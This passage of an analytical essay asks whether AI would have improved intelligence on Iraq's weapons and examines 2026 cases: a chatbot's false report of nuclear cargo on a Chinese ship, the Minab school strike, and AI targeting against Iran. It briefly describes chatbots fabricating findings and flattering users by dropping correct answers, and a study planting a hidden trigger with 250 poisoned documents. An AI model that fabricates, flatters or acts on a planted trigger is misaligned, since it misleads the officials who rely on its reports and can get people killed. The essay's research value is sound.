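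1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1, or a probability of 243/244 ≈ 99.6%.

If all five reports repeat what one person said, only the first adds evidence. The odds are then 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If that person would have told the same story whether or not it was true, the reports provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

A computer does this arithmetic perfectly, but it needs data on which reports share a source. In 2002 the CIA's reports usually didn't include this. To protect sources, the agency described them so vaguely that an analyst often couldn't tell whether five reports came from one person or five. Foreign services also shared intelligence without saying who had supplied it, so several governments could rely on the same source and take each other's agreement as confirmation.

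A model could look for signs of a common source, such as the same unusual detail or the same mistake. That would help a little, although two honest witnesses to the same event would also give matching details. It would be more reliable for the collecting agency to give every source a permanent code that the analyst, or at least the software, could see. Without such codes, a model that treated each report as independent would make the same error as a person and reach the 99.6% figure sooner.

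### Caveats that disappeared

The NIE was about 90 pages long and contained many warnings about weak evidence. On page 13, for example, the agencies admitted that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the Gulf War, but they had already stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. Staff had also removed phrases such as "we assess" from the summary while making it match a public paper prepared at the same time. The president's daily briefings were worse, because they were too short to include doubts and had headlines meant to attract attention.

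Combining the agencies' views also hid their disagreement about the evidence. The CIA and the Department of Energy both said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the CIA relied on the tubes, while the Department of Energy rejected the tubes and relied on weaker evidence, including the uranium story from Niger. Readers saw that "most agencies" agreed. This resembled the blended AI advice that Erskine and Miller fear a president might one day receive.

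The Cipher Brief expects AI to help here by recording how analysts weighed the evidence and how their views changed. That seems right, since a system could attach a source and a confidence level to every claim and reject any summary that left them out. Britain did something similar without AI after Lord Butler's 2004 review of its intelligence. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the later Chilcot inquiry, reports that the front pages of British assessments have since carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence.

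But the gain depends on what users ask for. If a president wants one page with a striking headline, a model, like a human analyst, has to leave something out. It also can't restore a doubt that an intelligence collector never recorded.

### Assumptions built on assumptions

Investigators use "layering" to mean building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. Analysts started their estimate of up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its past production and from its capacity to make more. They then saw satellite images of trucks moving at ammunition depots, assumed the cargo was chemical, and concluded that Iraq had enlarged its stockpile within the previous year. After the war, the government's image specialists decided that the activity was unrelated to chemical weapons.

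Layering also spread errors from one kind of weapon to another. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that the chemical weapons team had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a programme. Then Curveball's unreliable reports arrived. They didn't describe chemical weapons, but the team reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too, and became more confident that Iraq had them.

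Software should be good at exposing this kind of dependence. If every conclusion were linked to its supporting evidence, an analyst could delete Curveball's claims and see the chemical estimate weaken. The Cipher Brief also predicts better image analysis. Its example, a picture of a supposed mobile laboratory in Powell's speech, is a poor one because Powell's pictures of the laboratories were drawings based on sources' descriptions. The trucks are a better example, because software that tracked them over several years might have shown that their movements were routine.

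The underlying assumption, that Iraq still had weapons, would have been harder to remove. Analysts began with it as a reasonable hypothesis but gradually stopped testing it, and came to count even evidence against it as support. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. When UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate, found no mobile plants, the CIA wrote in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

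In twelve years the agencies didn't produce a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The intelligence officer responsible for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as an exercise in arguing the other side. An AI model would have an advantage here, because it can write that paper in a few minutes and has no career or reputation to risk. Readers might still dismiss the paper. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the inquiries, noted that Israeli intelligence set up a team to argue the contrary case and found its arguments unpersuasive.

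### Who chooses the question

Analysts asked whether the aluminium tubes *could* work in centrifuges. Every agency agreed that they could, with modifications, and the CIA stressed this agreement when briefing senior officials. A more useful question would have been whether the tubes were better suited to centrifuges or to rockets.

The Cipher Brief makes the same complaint about the whole estimate, arguing that the agencies answered "what is the evidence that Iraq has WMD?" when they should have asked how confident they were. It argues that AI can answer questions but can't ensure that people ask the right ones. It adds that AI cannot yet plan and evaluate, and cannot communicate.

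The statements about planning, evaluating and communicating are out of date. Current models plan and carry out long tasks, check their own work, and explain and defend their conclusions in conversation. The point about questions is still partly true. If asked the question about centrifuges, a good model in 2026 could easily reply that the comparison with rockets mattered more. But it couldn't ensure that anyone took up the suggestion, and neither could the Department of Energy's experts, who had been making that comparison for more than a year.

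### Public claims stronger than the intelligence

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraqi forces could have some of these weapons ready for use within 45 minutes of an order. Butler found that the dossier left out important warnings about the limits of the intelligence and shouldn't have included the 45-minute claim as it did (RFE/RL, 2004). Prime Minister Tony Blair told the House of Commons that the dossier was "extensive, detailed and authoritative", which Butler thought may have strengthened the impression that there was firmer intelligence behind it (PBS, 2004). But Butler found no deliberate distortion by politicians, and the Acronym Institute's summary of his review describes any blame as "collective".

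An AI could compare a draft speech with the intelligence and mark every sentence that claimed more than the evidence supported. Powell and his staff spent several days doing roughly this by hand, but Curveball's claims stayed in because nobody told Powell about the doubts surrounding them. An AI with access to the CIA's internal messages might have caught those claims. It would only have helped a speaker who wanted to be accurate, though, since a government that wanted a more alarming dossier could ask the same model to write one.

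Whether political pressure also distorted the intelligence itself is still disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had changed any analyst's judgment. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission hadn't given an adequate basis for judging whether the White House had pushed the agencies too little or too much. Rovner (2012), a political scientist, argues that pressure from policymakers led the agencies to publish worst-case scenarios as their estimates.

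Some of the commission's own evidence suggests that motives had a small effect. A Department of Energy analyst denied any pressure, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts also leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. A model wouldn't share the department's wish to avoid an awkward public position, but it might still lean towards the worst case if it were instructed to put the troops' safety first.

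### Would better analysis have changed the conclusion?

If Jervis's 2006 argument is right, even an excellent AI would have wrongly concluded that Iraq probably had weapons programmes, though with less confidence than the intelligence agencies. He argued that the agencies made serious mistakes, but that their central inference was reasonable given Iraq's history and behaviour, and more plausible than the alternatives. He thought careful analysts would have been less certain but would still have reached the same conclusion.

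Extending the earlier example illustrates his point. Suppose Iraq's record alone made the odds 4 to 1, or 80%, that it had kept some chemical or biological weapons. Five independent reports that each tripled the odds would raise the probability to 99.9%. If all five proved worthless, the probability would fall back to 80%, and an honest analyst would still conclude that Iraq had probably kept some weapons.

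The WMD Commission partly agreed with Jervis, since it thought that considering Saddam's political situation would probably not have led analysts to the truth. But its evidence supports his argument better for some weapons than for others. On nuclear weapons, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the tubes they wouldn't have judged that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. As late as December 2000, the agencies had seen no major steps towards rebuilding it. Without the tubes and the Niger documents, the conclusion should have gone back to "no good evidence of a programme", which reverses the finding. On biological weapons, the agencies moved from saying that Iraq *could* have them to saying that it *had* them largely because of Curveball, so a careful estimate would have returned to "could". Jervis's argument fits chemical weapons best, although analysts had been growing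 doubtful about those too.

His argument also weakens with time. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and searched for nearly four months before the invasion. Suppose that, if Iraq had weapons, the inspectors had an even chance of finding some each month. Each month without a discovery would then halve the odds that Iraq had them. Starting from 4 to 1, the odds would fall to 1 to 1 after two months and 1 to 4, or 20%, after four. The real chance of discovery was probably lower, since Iraq had hidden so much before, so the odds would have fallen more slowly. Even so, a system that adjusted its estimate after every empty site would have been less confident in March 2003 than in October 2002. The CIA's analysts had no reason to adjust theirs because they took an empty site as a sign of good hiding.

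### Did the war depend on the intelligence?

Paul Pillar, who was the senior US intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia when the war began, argued in 2006 that the Bush administration had already decided to remove Saddam for reasons other than the intelligence, and then used the intelligence selectively to persuade the public. He pointed out that the administration went to war without asking the intelligence agencies for any broad assessment of Iraq.

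There is good evidence for this. A senator, Richard Durbin, requested the NIE, and only in September 2002. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* relays claims that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before it was written. Jervis agreed with Pillar on this point, and E-International Relations quotes him as saying that the administration "would not be deflected by new information". The administration also ignored correct intelligence. Perkovich's *Truth or Dare* (2004) notes that the CIA doubted Saddam would give such weapons to terrorists, and that the White House and most of Congress paid no attention.

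The opposing view is that the false finding did much to bring about the war. Even if Bush didn't read the estimate, he received daily briefings that the WMD Commission said "overstated the case", so bad intelligence could have influenced him long before October 2002. And a president who has made up his mind still needs support from others. Congress voted to authorise force within days of receiving the estimate, and Blair based his case to the House of Commons on Iraq's weapons. Both legislatures would have been harder to persuade, particularly without the nuclear claim.

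Pillar is probably right about why the White House wanted the war, but the intelligence may still have affected whether it happened. An accurate AI assessment would have had its best chance of influencing members of Congress and the British Parliament, some of whom were undecided. They saw what their governments chose to show them. The NIE that Congress received included the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme, and a majority still voted for war.

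## Have AI systems misreported weapons of mass destruction?

At least one AI system appears to have done so. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence analyst relying on a chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials found the mistake. CNN made the case public on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

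The chatbot produced a false finding about nuclear weapons even though it had no political or career motive to do so. This is a problem for the argument that governments were wrong about Iraq's weapons because of motives a machine would lack. But a single case doesn't show how often AI makes such errors, or whether it makes them more often than people do.

### From a question about cargo to aircraft in the air

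The analyst worked for a special operations command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and concluded that the cargo included nuclear components. Because it could draw on classified intercepts, the chatbot was presumably a tool on a government network.

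The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. This second use may have done as much damage as the first, because officers know to be careful with a chatbot's answer but tend to assume that someone has done the usual analysis for a report in the standard format.

Commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said military planes were already in the air. These details come from the extract of CNN's article in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the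 ship continued its voyage.

The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's own text credits officials. The difference matters because, in CNN's version, the analyst who had used the chatbot never caught its mistake, and officials found it after several people had handled the report.

### What rests on four anonymous sources

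Everything known about the incident comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Other outlets have repeated or summarised CNN's article without confirming it independently. The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from the same source.

CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN didn't specify where the ship was headed. The public also doesn't know which chatbot the analyst used, what the analyst asked, or what made officials suspicious. The last gap is the most frustrating because it leaves unclear whether the system worked, though late, through a routine review, or whether it was luck that one officer asked an extra question.

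The claim about nearly starting a war is also uncertain. Boarding a Chinese ship in wartime would have been dangerous, and China might have responded with force or with a furious protest. Nobody can say how likely each response was, and the source may have been speaking loosely.

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a later request from the news agency AFP. No official account seems to have followed.

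Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and a strike in Iran, and to find out whether other serious failures had stayed secret. The senators relied on press reports and added no evidence of their own about the ship.

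CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. None of the accounts gives details of an earlier case, so it is unclear whether any of those errors involved weapons of mass destruction.

### How a chatbot could get the cargo wrong

The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination and reports that the chatbot made up its conclusion. The senators were more cautious, calling it a "potential AI-hallucination". The chatbot may instead have misread an ambiguous cargo entry or followed a hint in the analyst's question, and each of these causes would need a different fix.

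Hallucination has a fairly well understood cause. In September 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that language models guess because their makers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" favours a model that always answers. OpenAI illustrated this by comparing two of its small models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half the questions, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. It gave no more right answers than the older model, but only about a third as many wrong ones, because it declined more often. The test's designers chose hard questions, so these are not error rates for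 everyday use.

An intelligence analyst would much prefer the second model because it would be more likely to answer "I can't tell" when asked whether an unclear manifest entry referred to centrifuge parts.

A model can also mislead by dropping qualifications from what it summarises. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Some of the ten models they tested turned limited findings into general ones in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when asked to be accurate. The odds of overgeneralising were nearly five times higher for the models' summaries than for summaries by human experts. A model summarising intelligence could make the same error by turning "one source of unknown reliability says the plant makes nerve agent" into "the plant makes nerve agent". Officials lost caveats about Curveball in much the same way, but a model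 could make this error in thousands of reports a day.

AI models also tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. In about 15 per cent of cases the chatbot abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Sycophancy could easily arise in intelligence work. An analyst might reasonably ask, "What on this manifest could be for a nuclear programme?" But the question invites a list, and almost any industrial cargo includes something that could go on it, such as pumps, valves or high-strength metal. If the analyst then reports the list as a finding, a possible use is presented as the actual one. CIA analysts made the same mistake, without AI, over Iraq's aluminium tubes. The public doesn't know what the analyst in the ship case asked, so sycophancy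 is only one possible explanation.

An adversary could also plant the false information, for example by corrupting the text a model learns from. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden fault, and that larger models needed no more documents than smaller ones. The fault they tested was harmless (the model produced gibberish when given a secret phrase), and the largest model was small by commercial standards.

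A simpler way is to publish false material where a model will find it when it searches. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. They thought chatbots did this mainly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered, where there was little else to find.

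If they are right, a chatbot with a search tool is especially unreliable on secret weapons programmes. There is little reliable public information about them, so a few planted pages could make up much of what a search returns. Access to classified files would help, but spies and forgers can plant false material there too, as happened with the Niger documents.

### Old data and the school in Minab

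On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had no connection to weapons of mass destruction, but the suspected cause of the strike, an outdated record, could also produce a false report about such weapons.

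The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help manage its targets. Keating thinks outdated data fed into that system probably caused the strike. The senators' letter also refers to public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on old geographical data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note that identified the building as a school.

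People disagree about how much the AI contributed to this. Maven stores, displays and sorts information as well as making recommendations, so a target can pass through it without a model having selected it. If the record was wrong, an officer using it without AI could have made the same mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, held people responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and described targeting as a profession that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism.

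The case against the software's speed is stronger. Keating, citing Bloomberg, reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets that first day in an operation that Maven made possible. If rechecking one target takes half an hour, rechecking 1,000 takes 500 hours of skilled work, which is more than 60 people can do in an eight-hour shift. A slower campaign would have had the same faulty record, but people would have had more time to notice it. Critics made a similar point at a September hearing in Washington, which Oliverio (2026) describes in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

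The Pentagon also had fewer people working on the problem. *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general had found the department's civilian protection efforts largely "inactive".

Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This suggests that the company saw something in the software worth fixing, though it might have made the same change if the fault had been entirely human. The Pentagon's own inquiry could settle much of this. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for legislators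 to ask the department about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

A similar record could exist for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had chemical weapons plants in 1990. A database entry from that year would have been accurate when written but wrong a few years later, and a model that retrieved it in 2002 without accounting for the date would have reported an active weapons site. Unlike a hallucination, this error would have a genuine source, so an analyst who checked the citation would find that it matched.

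### Would people have done better?

People caught the error about the ship before anyone got hurt, so defenders of military AI can fairly say that the system as a whole, including the people in it, reached the right answer. But aircraft were already in the air by then, and every earlier reader who could have asked where the claim came from had apparently let it through. An organisation that regularly finds its mistakes this late will eventually find one too late to prevent harm. Experiments on why people accept machine output help to explain why readers might fail to question such a claim.

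Human analysts also make such errors without AI, and there is a close precedent. In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship, which waited at sea for weeks while governments argued. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where Saudi inspectors, with American advisers present, found none of the chemicals.

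The *Yinhe* case supports the view that false reports of this kind are an old problem. It also gives some reason to doubt that boarding the ship in 2026 would have led to war, since the earlier dispute caused nothing worse than lasting Chinese resentment. But the comparison is limited, because in 1993 China consented to the inspection and the United States was not fighting a war nearby.

People also misidentify things in combat. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a Navy investigation into a crew that mistook an American jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the watch did not order the crew to stop firing.

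Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, accepts the comparison with people but is less reassured by it. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. In her account, a bad officer doesn't question where the data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it is, and AI makes it much easier for that officer to feel confident while seeing less of the underlying data.

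This seems the most plausible reading of the ship case. A careless analyst in 1993 would still have had to read the manifest and write the report, and might have noticed while doing it that the evidence was weak. With a chatbot, the same analyst could skip both and still produce a document that looked careful.

### Fewer errors, many more reports

The Maritime Executive observes that recent leading models are less likely to make things up than older, cheaper chatbots. This is broadly right, as in the OpenAI comparison. If the analyst used an old or weak model, as government offices often do, a current one might well have avoided the mistake. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to be worse than older ones at keeping summaries within what the source supports. The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to those of the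 best models of late 2026.

The number of errors also depends on how much people use the models. Hegseth's AI strategy, published in January 2026, aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts ask chatbots 10,000 questions a day and that one answer in 1,000 contains a serious false claim. If checks catch 95 per cent of the ten false claims this produces each day, one still gets through every two days. A model ten times as accurate would reduce this to one every twenty days, but if analysts also asked ten times as many questions, it would return to one every two days.

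Better models may also make each remaining error harder to catch, because people who have seen a tool be right 999 times will probably check the thousandth answer less carefully. A false report can affect a nuclear decision without entering the nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the sensors and intelligence that support that system could give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

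### The rules for intelligence reports

The United States already has standards that should have stopped the ship report. After the failure over Iraq, Congress required the intelligence agencies to adopt common rules for analysis, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. It also defines terms of probability: "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in finished analysis, so that readers can trace a claim back to the original.

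These rules apply to finished analysis by the intelligence agencies. The news accounts don't make clear whether the analyst's report was finished analysis or a quicker report for military units, which might have faced lighter requirements. The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and staff to exercise appropriate judgement over them. But CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety rules.

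The analytic standards were not written with chatbots in mind, and a chatbot can follow their wording without doing the analysis they require. It can write "we assess with moderate confidence" as easily as any other phrase, and add a paragraph on alternative explanations that nobody has considered. When a person had to write these passages, the effort gave some assurance that the person had thought about the content.

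The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Nobody could meet that standard, just as no agency has ever published only correct human analysis. A more practical rule would be never to count a chatbot's answer as a source. Every factual claim would need a link to the supporting intercept, image or document, with its date, and a second person would open that link before the report could prompt a military operation. The report would also state where the author had used AI.

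If the chatbot invented the nuclear components, this check would have exposed the error, because neither the manifest nor any intercept would have mentioned them. If it misread an ambiguous entry, the second reader would at least have seen how little evidence supported the claim. The check takes time, but there is usually some time to investigate a cargo ship, which moves slowly and may be days from port, whereas a president who hears of incoming missiles has minutes to respond.

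## Would an AI heed the record of failed regime change?

Optimists also claim that an AI would not ignore how badly regime change has usually gone. A current model will describe this history if someone asks. But if people use a system only to find targets, this history won't come up, and a president can disregard a model's warning as easily as an official's. In February 2026 American intelligence agencies reportedly judged that attacking Iran was unlikely to bring down its government. President Trump attacked anyway, and AI was used to help choose the targets.

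### What the record consists of

The political scientist Alexander Downes built one of the two main datasets for his book *Catastrophic Success* (2021). It covers two centuries of cases in which one state removed another's leader or government. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, an article by the anti-war campaign World BEYOND War, puts the total at 120 cases and 153 intervening states. Downes tested whether the countries affected fared worse afterwards than others. According to George Washington University's notice of the book, he found that regime change makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and does not make conflict between the two states less likely.

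Downes offers two explanations. First, an invasion can break up the defeated army, leaving thousands of armed men unemployed and aggrieved. Second, the new leader has to satisfy both a foreign sponsor and a population at home, who usually want different things. Responsible Statecraft's review of the book (2021) reports that simply replacing one leader with another is the most common kind of regime change and the most likely to fail.

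Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, counted attempts instead. Of the 64 secret American operations between 1947 and 1989 in her *Covert Regime Change* (2018), 39 (61 per cent) failed to replace the government. Most also failed to stay secret, according to War on the Rocks. In her slightly different 2016 count, 9 of 14 coups succeeded, but American-backed armed groups overthrew their targets in only 5 of 36 attempts. Even when the United States got the government it wanted, relations between the two countries did not generally improve.

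A planner may therefore fail to remove the government at all, or remove it and still fail afterwards. O'Rourke's figures cover the first risk and Downes's the second.

### Do interveners just pick hard cases?

The raw record could make regime change look more harmful than it is, because governments usually target hostile or unstable countries, some of which would have had a civil war anyway. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home, but this doesn't show that hospitals kill them.

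Downes and Jonathan Monten addressed this objection in a 2013 study of whether regime change produces democracy. They compared countries that had undergone regime change with similar countries that had not, and found no democratic gain on average. Matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, so the study only partly answers the objection. There is also a bias in the other direction, because states prefer targets they expect to defeat and Downes's count leaves out failed attempts.

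How much the objection matters depends on what a leader wants to know. A leader who wants to predict the aftermath can use the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs before considering the particular case. If interveners pick hard cases, the country under discussion is probably a hard case too, so the gloomy base rate is the right starting point. The objection is strong when the leader wants to know whether intervening would be better than doing nothing, because that requires an estimate of what would happen without intervention.

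The record also includes successes. Ray, a political scientist who reviewed Downes's book, lists Germany, Japan and Italy after the Second World War, while noting how much they cost. He observes that in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya the old government was easy to remove but hard to replace. Germany and Japan had been industrial states before their total defeat, and the Allies then occupied them for years.

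An adviser, human or machine, has to decide which precedents resemble the case at hand. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that the quick capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, raised Trump's hopes for Iran. A model would have had information about both Venezuela and Iraq, but a user who asked it to plan "another Venezuela" would already have chosen the precedent.

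### Did leaders lack warnings over Iraq and Libya?

In January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, produced two papers on what might happen after Saddam Hussein fell. The council warned that Iraq's communities might fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it, and that building a stable democracy would be long and difficult. The next month General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called such estimates "wildly off the mark".

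The agencies that were wrong about Iraq's weapons were thus largely right about the aftermath. The Bush administration publicised their judgment about the weapons and made little use of their warning about the aftermath. The same warning from an AI would only have added another report to those the administration already had.

In March 2011 Britain, France, the United States and others intervened in Libya to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Rebels killed him that October, and by 2014 the country was in another civil war. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated and that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. It found that by the summer of 2011 the mission to protect civilians had drifted into regime change, with no strategy for what would follow. It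 saw no evidence that the government had properly analysed the rebellion. It also rejected the defence that the risks were clear only in hindsight, because the links between some Libyans and militant groups were already public.

An AI might have helped more here, because the analysis was missing and it could have given a minister a draft the same afternoon. But nobody in London in 2011 had forgotten Iraq, and knowing the record doesn't determine which lesson a leader takes from it. One lesson ministers apparently drew from Iraq was to keep ground troops out, which left the intervening states with little control over the militias.

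### Iran in 2026: the aims and the warnings

In 2016 Trump called regime change a "failed policy". *Trump said ‘we must abandon the failed policy of nation building’* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that on 28 February 2026, barely an hour after the first American and Israeli missiles struck Iran, Trump told Iranians that it was time to "seize control of your destiny". *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) counts the overthrow of the Islamic Republic among the operation's goals. Officials gave other reasons too, including setting back Iran's nuclear programme and pre-empting a missile attack, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the war aimed at regime change.

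About a week before the attack, the National Intelligence Council finished a classified report on what force could achieve. Price and Jalonick (2026) report in *U.S. intel assessment* that the council concluded neither limited strikes nor a long campaign would be likely to produce a new government, even if the attackers killed the current leaders. No opposition group was ready to take over, and the establishment would try to preserve continuity. The CIA had separately considered several scenarios, including one in which hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, replaced the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

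Officials often leak proof of their own foresight once a war has gone badly, but these two reports came out too early for that. Banco, a Reuters journalist, published the CIA's assessment on the first day of the war, and the council's report was in the newspapers by the second week. A later disclosure calls for more caution, because the dangers it described were obvious by the time it appeared. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had warned Trump in person that a more radical successor would be more willing to seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran could block the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil.

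Trump also heard the opposite case. Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026), which summarises the Journal's article, reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and senior American officials argued that Iran was at its weakest in decades. Senior Pentagon officials worried about casualties and dwindling munitions but ultimately persuaded Trump that American power could prevail, and he chose the more hopeful of the two forecasts.

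### Where the war stands

The Islamic Republic is still in power. Khamenei died in the opening strikes, and within ten days Iran's clerics had chosen his son Mojtaba, reputedly more hardline, to succeed him. Stephen N R's *‘They are calling the shots’* reports that by early December 2026 the CIA's director was describing the Revolutionary Guards as "calling the shots". In August Mohsen Rezaei, a Guards veteran who now runs Iran's top security council, suggested that the country might need to reconsider its rejection of nuclear weapons. Washington justified the war partly as a way to keep Iran from getting the bomb, but the war may have made Iran's leaders keener to build one.

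The two governments signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but talks have stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that strikes continue, but less intensely than in the spring. On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while the American navy continued to blockade Iranian ports, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

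Whether this counts as failure depends on the aim. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, argued in June that the war had achieved none of Trump's stated goals. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, maintains that his forces met their military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. American assessments reported by RUSI during a ceasefire suggested that Iran could still field up to 70 per cent of its mobile missile launchers, which makes even his claim look overstated. The intelligence council's forecast about regime change has been right so far.

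### What people asked the machines to do

The best-documented uses of AI in the war concern how to strike targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used Maven, its targeting software, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* adds that Claude provided a "reasoning layer" inside Maven. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. AI also cut the time needed to get a threat warning to an aircrew from twenty or thirty minutes to a few seconds.

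By July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. These systems weren't assessing whether more strikes would lead to strategic success. The article's headline therefore blames AI unfairly. Former officials told O'Connor that the software mostly did what its makers had programmed it to do.

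In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla, a veteran defence analyst, argues that the campaign also belongs to a record of mostly failed attempts to win wars by bombing an enemy's homeland. The United States flattened North Korean cities but only fought to a draw, and it lost in Vietnam despite dropping more bombs on the North than had fallen on Nazi Germany. Arquilla grants that bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999, but thinks air power works better when it supports ground troops. If he is right, AI made the United States much faster at something that seldom works, and better targeting would not have changed the result. Air force generals have told him they hope AI will solve the problem. He thinks the attacks on Iran, Gaza and Lebanon prove that it won't, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three recent campaigns.

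### Prediction gets cheaper, judgement doesn't

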